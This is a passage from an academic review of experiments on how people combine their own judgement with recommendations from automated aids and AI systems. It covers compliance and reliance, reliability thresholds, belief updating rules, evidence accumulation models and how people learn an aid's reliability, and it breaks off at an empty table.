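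The size of the ideal shift makes the reason clearer. With equal base rates and costs, and an aid of reliability r that is equally accurate on both kinds of case, the best cutoff moves by

ln[r / (1 − r)] / d′

in the direction of the recommendation. The numerator grows as the aid becomes more reliable. The denominator shrinks as the task becomes harder for the person. Both changes call for a larger shift.

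Suppose the person with d′ = 2 always moves the cutoff by 0.55, however reliable the aid is. This shift is ideal for an aid that is 75% reliable. With a 60% aid the shift is too large, so the person follows the aid too much and is right 83.3% of the time, slightly less than without help. With a 95% aid the shift is too small, so the person follows the aid too little and is right 92.6% of the time, when 96.0% is possible.

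Shifting too little lowers accuracy more when the task is harder. With a 90%-reliable aid, the best shift for someone with d′ = 1 is 2.2, which makes 90% of decisions correct. A shift of 0.55 makes only 82% correct. For someone with d′ = 2, a shift of 0.55 gives an accuracy less than two percentage points below the best possible.

Real people do not hold their shifts completely constant. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave 80 students a simulated quality control task in which they judged products by the length of bars on a screen. Half of the products were faulty. Without an aid, the students had an average d′ of 1.79. Half of them then worked with a strong aid, whose red and green cues were each correct 90% of the time (d′ = 2.6). The other half worked with an aid whose red and green cues were each correct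 70% of the time (d′ = 1.05). Everyone practised with feedback, but only half of each group kept receiving it during the 200 trials that followed.

The table shows the average cutoff shifts after red cues (compliance) and green cues (reliance in Meyer's sense). The ideal shifts come from the formula above, and the best joint d′ comes from Meyer and Kuchar's approximation.

| Aid and feedback | Shift after red | Shift after green | Ideal shift | Joint d′ | Best joint d′ |
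|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, with feedback | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 90%, without feedback | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 70%, with feedback | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 70%, without feedback | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The students complied more with the better aid. Without feedback, though, they used it too little, and their joint d′ of 2.0 was not significantly better than their performance alone. Feedback raised the joint d′ to 2.5, still slightly below the aid's own 2.6.

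The weak aid made performance worse, with or without feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students should have ignored it because it was less sensitive than they were. But if the aid's errors were independent of the students' errors, ideal use would have raised d′ slightly. The average shifts were not too large, so the loss must have another cause. One possibility is inconsistent use. If a student copied the weak aid on a fifth of trials and ignored it on the rest, their d′ would fall from 1.79 to about 1.6. Fatigue is another possibility, because the unaided trials always came first and there were only 60 of them.

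Wiczorek and Meyer found little support for their expectation that people rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Students who reported more trust after training responded more to green cues (a correlation of 0.31), but not to red ones, and confidence in their own performance predicted neither response. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the task as teamwork and feel they should both contribute something themselves and use some of the aid's help. This would explain why people underuse good aids and still follow bad ones, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

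### False alarms and misses

Two aids with the same reliability can affect compliance differently. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms weaken only people's response to alarms and misses weaken only their reliance on the aid's silence, as Meyer's distinction implies.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were 60% reliable. Over 80 trials, one produced 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other 32 misses and no false alarms. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

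| Share of trials in which the participant agreed with the aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms | 35% | none occurred |
| Correct silences | 92% | 82% |
| Misses | none occurred | 5% |

As the theory predicts, misses made people check the gauge when the aid was silent but did not weaken their response to alarms. Participants with the miss-prone aid reacted to a correct alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds).

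False alarms affected how participants responded to both the alarm and its silence. Participants took 1.69 seconds to react to a correct alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. While the alarm was silent, they also tracked the target less accurately than the perfect-aid group, which suggests that they were watching the gauge unnecessarily, since the silence was always correct.

This loss of reliance barely changed their final decisions. They agreed with 92% of correct silences, compared with 93% in the perfect-aid group. Their performance on the tracking task suffered instead, which a researcher who recorded only whether people agreed with the aid would have missed.

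Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons why false alarms do broader damage. For example, an alarm interrupts other work, and a false one is easier to notice than a miss, so it may lower a person's opinion of the whole system. In the 2012 experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, students used green cues only when red cues were highly accurate, which also suggests a broader effect.

The evidence that false alarms do more harm overall is less consistent. In the gauge task, d′ was 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 2.61 with the miss-prone aid, but overall tracking error did not differ significantly between the two groups, which had only seven or eight people each. In a study of simulated baggage screening, Bartlett found no evidence that false alarms harmed performance more than misses did. That aid was 95% reliable, so participants met far fewer errors of either kind. The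 extra harm may depend on how often false alarms occur and on whether the person has other tasks to attend to.

### Is there a 70% threshold?

The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to be worth having is about 70%, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes how the figure came about and repeats the analysis with a different method.

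Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid. They gave a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies that tested several levels of reliability received +2 or −2. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to reliability, which crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

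This scoring discards a lot of information. A large effect in a small study can count as 0, while a tiny effect in a large study counts as +1. Rein and colleagues, who were working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, measured the size of each effect instead. They used Cohen's d, the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. They also excluded seven of the original studies, mostly because these lacked a suitable comparison with unaided performance, and added three others. Their 34 comparisons gave the line

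d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. The similarity to 70% is less reassuring than it looks, because the confidence interval now ran from 39% to 72%. Nine of the 12 studies were also in the original review, so the two estimates are far from independent.

The evidence that aids below the threshold do harm is even weaker. Only two of the 12 studies included negative effects, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossover to estimate. In one of the two, the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, people without an aid had a d′ of about 3, which corresponds to roughly 93% correct answers, so it is unsurprising that a 60%-reliable aid did little to help them.

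Other tasks gave very different results at similar reliability, so a single threshold cannot describe them all. In an artificial visual search task, an aid that was 67% reliable improved performance by around three standard deviations. In a simulated drone mission, performance was worse with an aid that was 64% reliable in every comparison, by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations.

The decision rules suggest that an aid's reliability is better compared with the person's own accuracy. Let a be the person's accuracy alone and r the aid's reliability. Someone who flips a coin to choose between their own judgment and the aid's is right (a + r) / 2 of the time. Someone who uses probability matching, and so follows the aid a fraction r of the time, is right r² + (1 − r)a of the time. Both values exceed a only if r is greater than a, so the break-even point for people who use either rule is their own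 accuracy. It would be 70% for someone who is right 70% of the time, and 84% for the person with d′ = 2. If the person used ideal cutoffs and their errors were independent of the aid's, even an aid less accurate than the person could not lower their accuracy.

Later experiments fit this relative view better than a fixed threshold. In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, the 70%-reliable aid lowered the performance of students whose unaided d′ corresponds to about 81% correct answers. Bartlett and McCarley found that an 85%-reliable aid improved performance and a 60%-reliable aid did not, which is consistent with a threshold of 70% or any other value between 60% and 85%.

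Applying a threshold also requires a meaningful reliability figure. Rein and colleagues evaluated a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close, and its measured reliability depended on which cases they counted. It exceeded 65% when they gave the program credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, including pairs that were never near a conflict. When they gave no credit for correctly unflagged pairs, it fell below 39%, the lower end of the interval.

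An unhelpful aid can also slow people down. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to sort shapes into two categories with no aid, an aid that was right 82% of the time, or an aid that was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Students gave correct answers more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, while the 82% aid produced no significant change in overall speed. Each aid had its own session and on-screen character. In a second experiment, which mixed aids of different reliability at random, reliability had less influence on performance and the correctness of each suggestion had more.

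## How does one recommendation change a person's judgement?

People's choices show only part of a recommendation's effect. A recommendation may make someone less sure of their first answer even if they keep it, and someone who switches may have been close to switching anyway. To detect these changes, some researchers ask people for a probability before and after the advice, and others measure how long each decision takes.

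### Beliefs before and after advice

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 US residents. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way an AI arrives at its recommendations.) For each face, participants used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could move the slider again. Each participant's chance of a $6 bonus depended on one randomly chosen answer, from before or after the advice, under a payment rule that rewarded honest probabilities. Participants received no feedback during the task. Excluding the few rounds in which participants ran out of time, the experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

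The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants' first judgements were right 62% of the time, if a probability above 50% counts as a judgement that the person was over 21. Half of the participants received no information about the AI's accuracy. The researchers told the other half that the AI was right 76% of the time overall, 83% of the time for people over 21 and 70% of the time for people under 21.

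Participants hardly changed their answers when the recommendation confirmed a confident judgement. If they had first given a probability of at least 90%, the recommendation "Over 21" changed it by less than one percentage point on average. They changed their answers most when the recommendation contradicted a confident judgement. Among first answers of 10% or less, the average rose from 2.5% to 32% after "Over 21". The change was smaller when participants were unsure, with first answers between 40% and 50% rising by only 8 points.

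Kovach and colleagues also estimated a *non-updating threshold*, the point beyond which agreement from the AI no longer changed the average belief. It was 62% after "Over 21" and 31% after "Under 21". So a participant who thought a person was 65% likely to be over 21 typically did not become more confident when the AI agreed.

Knowing the AI's error rates made almost no difference. The thresholds were 59% and 30% in the informed group and 64% and 31% in the uninformed group, and both groups left 78.6% of their answers unchanged. After the task, the informed group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, although they had read that it was 76%. The uninformed group's average estimate was 67%, so there was little error to correct.

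### Comparison with Bayes' rule

The error rates given to the informed group allow a rough Bayesian calculation. An "Over 21" recommendation appears for 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21, so its likelihood ratio is 0.83 / 0.30 ≈ 2.8. A prior of 2.5% corresponds to odds of 0.026. Multiplying by 2.8 gives odds of 0.071, or a probability of about 7%, compared with the observed average of 32%.

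The next table makes the same comparison for other first judgements, using the middle of each range where the average is not available.

| First probability of "over 21" | Recommendation | Observed change | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | +29 points | +4 points |
| 40–50% | Over 21 | +8 points | +24 points |
| 50–60% | Under 21 | −8 points | −32 points |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | −20 points | −7 points |

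Participants changed their judgement too much when they were confident and too little when they were unsure. They also changed it too little when the AI agreed with a moderate judgement. Bayes' rule would raise a belief of 62% to 82% after the AI recommended "Over 21", but participants stopped adjusting their judgement at 62%.

These calculations apply Bayes' rule to average priors, although strictly it should apply to each answer separately. This makes little difference here, because for answers between 0% and 10% that average 2.5%, the average Bayesian posterior must lie between 5.9% and 6.6%.

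A more serious limitation of the Bayesian predictions is that they treat the AI's errors as independent of the participant's, although both judged the same image. A participant could believe that the AI is especially informative about certain faces, but to justify the observed averages, participants would have to give "Over 21" a likelihood ratio of about 18 when they were nearly sure the person was younger, and about 1.4 when they were unsure. Kovach and colleagues checked whether the AI's actual errors supported such a difference by estimating its recommendation rates separately for different first judgements. Bayes' rule predicted participants' answers about as badly with these rates as with the overall ones.

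The large changes may still have been sensible. Participants were right only 62% of the time overall, yet they gave probabilities of 96% or more for 14% of faces. An overconfident person has good reason to move further from their stated probability than Bayes' rule would require, because disagreement also suggests that they were too sure of their first judgement. Kovach and colleagues list this reassessment among several possible explanations.

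### Grether's rule and automation neglect

Economists often describe departures from Bayes' rule with a formula that David Grether introduced in 1980. It keeps the structure of Bayes' rule but lets people give each source of evidence too much or too little weight. In the version that Kovach and colleagues used,

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β₁ × (prior odds)^β₂ × e^α

Here β₁ is the weight on the recommendation, β₂ is the weight on the person's first judgement, and α is a general leaning towards one answer, in this case "over 21". With β₁ = β₂ = 1 and α = 0, the formula is Bayes' rule. The best fit to the face experiment was β₁ = 0.51, β₂ = 0.78 and α = 0.14, so participants gave the AI less weight than their own judgement.

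Agarwal and colleagues applied the same idea, without α, to professional radiologists who estimated the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays. The AI reported a probability for each abnormality instead of a yes-or-no recommendation. The weights come from 68 of the study's 227 radiologists, who assessed the same patients with and without the AI. Their own judgement had a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26. At that weight, evidence that should multiply the odds of disease by nine multiplies them by only 9^0.26 ≈ 1.8.

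Agarwal and colleagues call it *automation neglect* when people give the AI less weight than their own information, and *automation bias* when they give it more. Automation neglect wastes useful evidence, but it can't explain why a radiologist would do worse with the AI than without it. If the radiologist's only mistake is to move too little in the right direction, any decision that changes will improve, given the evidence available. But in the experiment, the AI made assessments worse when its prediction was uncertain and when the radiologist had been confident that there was no abnormality. These losses offset the gains elsewhere, so radiologists did not improve on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

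Mistakenly treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence can explain the harm. Suppose an abnormality affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist notices a suspicious shadow and estimates the probability at 60%. The AI analyses the same image and reports 30%. A radiologist who treats that figure as independent evidence becomes more confident, because 30% is well above the 10% base rate. But the AI's figure already reflects the shadow, and if the AI rated the shadow as less suspicious than the radiologist did, the radiologist should become less confident. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of error when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. On average they raised their estimates, whereas a Bayesian who allowed for the shared information would have lowered them.

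The estimated severity of automation neglect depends on the model's other assumptions. If the model assumes that radiologists correctly allow for the shared information, the weight on the AI is 0.53 instead of 0.26. This version fits the data worse, but both versions give the AI less weight than the radiologist's own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy by the combined opinion of five specialists, because many of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

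Grether's rule multiplies the odds, so the change it predicts in a person's probability approaches zero as their prior approaches zero. But participants in the face experiment moved most when their priors were near zero. The rule also has no range of beliefs in which agreement from the AI leaves a person's judgement unchanged.

### Updating without error rates

Bayes' rule and Grether's rule both require the person to have some idea of how often the aid would give the same recommendation if the truth were different. Someone using an unfamiliar AI system may have no idea. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, suggest that such a person can still use the content of the recommendation as a restriction on what they may believe. In *inertial updating*, the person adopts the permitted belief closest to their prior.

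They give the example of a medical AI that reports that 80% of similar patients improved after a treatment. Suppose a doctor had given no improvement a probability of 50%, partial improvement 30% and complete improvement 20%. The doctor's new belief has to give improvement a total probability of 80%. Under the distance measures that they class as Bayesian, the new belief closest to the old one gives the three outcomes probabilities of 20%, 48% and 32%. Partial improvement is still one and a half times as likely as complete improvement.

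In the face experiment, "More likely Over 21" permits any probability of at least 50%. Someone at 70% already satisfies this and stays there. Someone at 2.5% would have to move to 50%, which requires complete acceptance of the recommendation. A weighted version of the rule allows for partial acceptance:

posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × closest permitted belief

The *contraction rule*, from Ke, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *Learning from a black box*, looks similar:

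posterior = ε × prior + (1 − ε) × ρ

Here ρ is a fixed belief that the person takes the recommendation to represent, and 1 − ε is the weight the person gives it, which Ke and colleagues interpret as trust. The best fit after "Over 21" was ε = 0.70 and ρ = 85%. With these values, the recommendation moves everyone's belief towards 85%, so people who started above 85% become less confident.

If a person applies the contraction rule repeatedly, the order of the recommendations matters. With ε = 0.70, the latest recommendation has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%. Ke and colleagues show that the rule can bias a person towards recent advice. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence does not affect the posterior.

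The table compares the observed changes after "Over 21" with each rule's predictions, which use the parameter values Kovach and colleagues estimated. In the final row, the boundary can differ from 50%, because some people may take "more likely" to mean clearly more than half. The estimated boundary was 68%.

| Change after "Over 21", in percentage points | Prior 2.5% | Prior 45% | Prior 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
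| Observed average | +29 | +8 | less than 1 |
| Bayes' rule | +4 | +24 | +3 |
| Grether's rule | +7 | +17 | 0 |
| Contraction rule | +25 | +12 | −3 |
| Weighted inertial updating, boundary 50% | +27 | +3 | 0 |
| Weighted inertial updating, estimated boundary | +27 | +9 | 0 |

Kovach and colleagues tested the rules by fitting them to 70% of the data and predicting the rest. On their scale, a rule scores 0% if it predicts no better than assuming that nobody changes their mind, and 100% if it predicts as well as is possible from the prior and the recommendation. Grether's rule scored 42%. The contraction rule and the simpler inertial rule both scored 91%, and the inertial rule with an estimated boundary scored 95%.

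A very flexible rule could score well simply because it can fit almost anything. To check this, Kovach and colleagues also fitted the rules to artificial data, which were random except that beliefs never moved away from the recommendation and a higher first judgement never led to a lower final one. Grether's rule and the contraction rule reproduced these data almost perfectly. The simpler inertial rule, which has only one adjustable number, could not, so its success with the real data is more informative than theirs.

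Kovach and Tserenjigmid also helped devise inertial updating. Before collecting the data, they committed to comparing it with Grether's rule, but they added the contraction rule and the tests of the three patterns later. The results for individuals are less clear than the averages. Inertial updating with an estimated boundary made better predictions than Grether's rule for 62% of participants and worse predictions for the rest. The contraction rule did about as well as inertial updating at the individual level. Only 47% of participants showed a clear non-updating threshold.

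### Small adjustments or occasional large ones

Participants changed only 21% of their answers, and when they did change one, they moved it by 36 points on average. The average change across all answers was 8 points, but most participants did not make small adjustments. The AI's recommendation contradicted their first judgement in 37.5% of cases. Even if every change followed a contradiction, participants kept their answer after at least four in ten contradictions. Weighted inertial updating does not predict this, because it implies that people move at least a little after every contradiction unless they give the AI no weight.

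The same averages could come from people who usually ignore the AI and occasionally accept its recommendation. Someone who ignores "Over 21" in 70% of cases and adopts a belief of 85% in the rest would produce exactly the average the contraction rule predicts. Bartlett and McCarley's colour-judgement experiments also did not show whether people shifted their judgements partway or occasionally deferred completely.

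The gain in accuracy is also consistent with participants occasionally accepting the AI's advice. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 66% after the advice, or 4.4 points before rounding. Following the AI in every disagreement would have added 14.5 points. If participants were equally likely to switch after right and wrong advice, they switched in about 30% of disagreements. A participant who raises their estimate of the probability that someone is 21 or older from 2.5% to 32% has changed their belief a great deal but still thinks that person is under 21. A researcher who recorded only choices would see no effect in this case.

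In the inertial model, participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher gave its recommendations about 3 percentage points more weight, and those who rated their confidence in their own first judgements ten points higher gave them about 3 points less. Neither rating predicted a participant's threshold. The researchers asked for both ratings only at the end, so participants may have based them partly on how often they had followed the AI.

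The pattern may extend beyond yes-or-no recommendations. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data and found suggestive evidence that a confident AI prediction also had its largest effect when it contradicted a confident judgement. They also looked at an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people changed their beliefs in similar ways whether identical advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

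### Evidence accumulation and response times

The rules so far describe a person's final judgement. *Evidence accumulation models* also describe how the judgement forms over time, so they predict both the choice and how long it takes. They assume that a person gathers evidence until there is enough for one of the possible answers. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers have extended these models from simple laboratory tasks to safety-critical work.

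In one type, the *race model*, each answer has its own running total of evidence, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) review how psychologists use such models to explain choices and response times together. In a version called the *linear ballistic accumulator*, each total rises at a constant rate during a decision, and

response time = (threshold − starting point) / rate + time to see the display and press a key

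The starting points and rates vary randomly from one decision to the next, so the wrong answer sometimes wins.

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) applied this model to a simulated air traffic control task. Twenty-four people judged whether two aircraft would come within five nautical miles of each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions over two days, half of them with an aid that displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" and was wrong once in every ten trials. They had eight seconds to respond and received feedback after each error. The researchers compared trials with the aid to similar trials without it.

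| | Correct answers | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 94% | 2.08 seconds |
| Similar trials without advice | 89% | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.48 seconds |
| Similar trials without advice | 89% | 2.02 seconds |

Advice could affect the race by speeding up the total for the recommended answer (*excitation*) or by slowing down the total for the other answer (*inhibition*). Excitation should make correct answers faster when the advice is correct, but the table shows no sign of this. Inhibition should make correct answers slower when the advice is wrong, and they were slower.

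An example with invented numbers shows how inhibition can improve accuracy without saving time. Suppose each total has to rise by 1 unit, the correct one at 0.5 units per second and the wrong one at 0.3. Ignoring the time to see the display and press a key, the correct total would finish in 2 seconds and the wrong one in 3.3. Correct advice slows the wrong total to 0.2 units per second, so it would need 5 seconds. The correct total still takes 2 seconds, but random variation is now less likely to make the wrong one finish first. Wrong advice slows the correct total to 0.4 units per second instead, so it takes 2.5 seconds and the wrong total is more likely to finish first.

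When Strickland and colleagues fitted the model, they found both effects, but inhibition was much larger and accounted for most of both the gains from correct advice and the losses from wrong advice. They argue that this lets people benefit from an aid without depending on it completely. Inhibition can only hold back an answer, so the person still has to gather evidence from the display to reach one.

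Response times also help show whether advice changes the evidence or the cutoff, which choices alone cannot. In signal detection theory, advice that adds a fixed amount to the evidence has the same effect on choices as advice that moves the cutoff. The race model can separate the two because changes in the rate of evidence accumulation and changes in the threshold affect response times differently. Strickland and colleagues tested a version in which people changed their thresholds in response to each recommendation, and found no support for it. A second look at the display after surprising advice could also explain the slower answers, but it would not by itself explain the drop in accuracy.

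The payment scheme may have encouraged people to be cautious. Participants gained one point for each correct answer and lost one for wrongly rejecting advice, but lost nine for accepting wrong advice. Someone who copied every recommendation in a block of 600 would have earned nothing, because the 60 errors would have cancelled the 540 points gained from correct answers. Accepting a recommendation is the better choice only if it is at least 83% likely to be right. Participants knew that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was especially large, but not how large.

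If the aid's errors were independent of theirs, participants followed the aid too little to be as accurate as possible, but too much to earn as many points as possible. Under that assumption, the best cutoffs for accuracy would have made them right 98% of the time after correct advice and 63% after wrong advice. The best cutoffs for earning points would have given 93% and 84%. The observed figures, 94% and 73%, lie between the two.

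People may use a more reliable aid differently. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with the same kind of task, compared aids that were 75% and 95% reliable. The more reliable aid had larger effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it more. The model indicated that people used the 75% aid mainly as an advisor. With the 95% aid, they also accumulated evidence directly from the recommendation, so the advice could push them towards an answer.

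If advice adds enough evidence for the recommended answer, the person can respond before looking carefully at the aircraft. Inhibition does not make these *automation-driven* responses possible in the same way. They save effort when the aid is right but remove a safeguard when it is wrong. The finding also limits how far the first experiment generalises, because the aid in that experiment was only about as accurate as the participants.

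*An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (2025) stresses that valid conclusions from such models depend on a close match between the task and the model's assumptions. The aircraft task involved thousands of similar decisions that took about two seconds each, whereas the radiologists spent nearly three minutes on each patient and could reconsider several findings. A single race between two answers therefore describes the radiologists' work less naturally.

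In the follow-up experiment, people who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice also reported more trust in the aid. The first experiment found no significant link between trust ratings and how much the aid helped or harmed a person, but with 24 participants it could have been too small to detect one. The later correlation suggests that trust could affect decisions by leading people to use advice more directly, but people may instead come to trust the aid because using it that way has worked well.

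## How do people learn how reliable an aid is?

Some participants in the experiments described so far read the aid's error rates before they began. People who use an aid at work or at home often have to judge its reliability from its record alone. They see what it recommended and sometimes find out whether it was right. Psychologists have proposed several models of how these outcomes change a person's reliability estimate. The models differ mainly in how much weight they give recent outcomes compared with older ones.

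### Counting successes and failures

The *beta-binomial model* is the simplest Bayesian account. It assumes that the aid is right with the same unknown probability, r, in every case. Before seeing any outcomes, the person considers some values of r more plausible than others, and a *beta distribution* with two parameters, a and b, expresses these beliefs:

plausibility of r ∝ r^(a − 1) × (1 − r)^(b − 1)

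The parameters act like imagined past cases: a cases in which the aid was right and b cases in which it was wrong. The prior mean is a / (a + b), and the total a + b is the *strength* of the prior. After c correct recommendations and f wrong ones, Bayes' rule simply adds the real cases to the imagined ones:

reliability estimate = (a + c) / (a + b + c + f)

Suppose a person starts with a mean of 0.7 and a strength of 10, which means 7 imagined successes and 3 imagined failures. After 8 real successes and 2 real failures, the estimate is 15/20 = 0.75. One more failure lowers it to 15/21, or about 0.71. With the same prior mean but a strength of 100, the first ten outcomes would move the estimate only from 0.70 to 0.71.

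The change after each outcome can also be written as

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (strength + number of outcomes so far),

where the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The steps shrink as experience accumulates. If the person in the example still had an estimate of 0.75 when the aid failed on the hundredth case, the estimate would fall by less than one percentage point.

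This calculation gives one overall figure. To know the predictive values of both an alarm and silence, a person needs to keep two separate counts.

### Recency and the delta rule

The beta-binomial estimate depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, so their order makes no difference. In the example, the estimate is 0.75 whether the eight successes come before or after the two failures. Whatever prior the person starts with, the model therefore cannot produce a *recency effect*, in which recent outcomes influence the estimate more than older ones.

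The *delta rule* can. It moves the estimate a constant fraction of the way towards each outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, and α is the *learning rate*. With α = 0.2, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.75 to 0.60, compared with 0.71 in the beta-binomial model. The rule has the same form as the contraction rule for advice, with the aid's success or failure in place of its recommendation. As in that rule, older outcomes have less influence, and the order of outcomes matters. Starting from 0.70, eight successes followed by two failures give 0.61, while two failures followed by eight successes give 0.91.

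This is a flaw if the aid's reliability never changes, because a person who uses the delta rule keeps reacting to chance runs of successes and failures. With α = 0.2 and an aid that is always 75% reliable, the estimate typically differs from the true reliability by about 14 percentage points, however long the person uses the aid. But it helps when reliability changes, for instance because the weather affects a sensor. Suppose an aid has been right in 90 of 100 cases and its reliability then drops to 50%. After 20 more cases, a person who began with a prior mean of 0.9 and a strength of 10 would still have a beta-binomial estimate of about 84% on average. The estimate of a person using the delta rule would average close to 50%.

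A Bayesian who thought the aid's reliability might change would also give recent outcomes more weight. A recency effect is therefore evidence against the assumption of fixed reliability, but not against Bayesian learning in general.

### Aids whose reliability changes

*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments in which an aid's reliability changed without warning. The researchers also ran a third experiment with the same task. Students at the University of Western Australia classified vessels on a map into six types. For each vessel, a student chose a type, rated their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The student then learned the correct answer and used a slider, which always started at 50%, to give the probability that the aid's next classification would be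 correct.

| Condition | Vessels | Aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| High start | 120 | 90% for 40 vessels, then 75% |
| Low start | 120 | 60% for 40 vessels, then 75% |
| Constant | 160 | 75% throughout |
| Alternating, high first | 160 | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 vessels each |
| Alternating, low first | 160 | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 vessels each |
| Small drop | 160 | 90% for 40 vessels, 70% for 40, then 90% |
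| Medium drop | 160 | 90% for 40 vessels, 50% for 40, then 90% |
| Large drop | 160 | 90% for 40 vessels, 30% for 40, then 90% |

Only students in the three drop conditions received any information about the aid's reliability in advance. They read that it had been right 90% of the time.

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The most recent outcome strongly affected their estimates, but a period of low reliability also kept them lower after the aid had improved.

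A delta rule with a single learning rate has trouble producing both a strong response to the latest outcome and a lasting memory of a bad spell, because a high rate soon erases the memory and a low rate makes the response too weak.

### Which model fits best?

In 2024 the same four researchers and a fifth colleague fitted eight models to each student's series of estimates. Of the 260 students, they excluded 20 who did not seem to be using the slider seriously, leaving 240 across the eight conditions. Three of the models were the beta-binomial model, the simple delta rule and a baseline in which the estimate never changes.

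The *two-kernel delta rule* assumes that a person keeps two running estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the gap between them exceeds a threshold, because a large gap suggests that the aid has changed. Suppose both estimates start at 0.75, the learning rates are 0.05 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.3.

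| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Failure | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Success | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The first failure barely changes the report, the second makes it collapse, and one success restores most of the loss.

The *change-point model*, which Gallistel and colleagues proposed in 2014, assumes that people leave their estimate alone until they have enough evidence that it is wrong. They then test whether the aid's reliability has changed. If they decide that it has, they discard everything before the change and estimate reliability from later outcomes. They can also reconsider, and cancel the last change they thought they had detected. Suppose an aid is right in 36 of its first 40 cases and 3 of the next 10. A person who detects no change would estimate its reliability at 39/50, or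 78%, and one who detects a change after the fortieth case would say 30%. (This ignores any prior.)

The other three models assume that people consult a small sample of memories. In the first, the person recalls one past outcome, usually a recent one, and bases the estimate on it alone. The chance of recalling each outcome equals its weight under the delta rule, so this model predicts the same estimates as the delta rule on average, but much more erratic ones. In the second, the person uses either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes. In the third, *contingent sampling*, the person recalls earlier occasions when the aid had the same recent record. For example, if the aid was right and then wrong on its last two recommendations, the person recalls what happened after it was right and then wrong before.

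Memories can also include the circumstances of each case. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a model in which each stored experience contains features of the task and any information the interface gave about the aid. The person's expectation depends on these cues, so it can be wrong when a familiar cue is missing or a new one appears. The vessel experiments did not test this kind of learning, because the aid's errors were unrelated to the features of the vessels.

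To compare the eight models, the researchers used the *Bayesian information criterion*:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of estimates the student gave, and L is the likelihood of those estimates under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower values are better. Each extra parameter adds about 5 points when n is 160. The two-kernel rule has two more parameters than the simple delta rule, so it had to fit the estimates considerably better to get a lower value.

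The two-kernel rule had the best total score in seven of the eight conditions. In the alternating condition that began with low reliability, the first memory model scored best and the two-kernel rule came second. That result depended heavily on one student with an unusual pattern of answers, and without that student the two-kernel rule scored best there too.

The results for individuals were much more mixed. The evidence clearly favoured one model for 83% of the students. For each kind of model, the table gives its lowest and highest share of these students across the conditions.

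| Best-fitting model | Share of clearly classified students |
|---|---|
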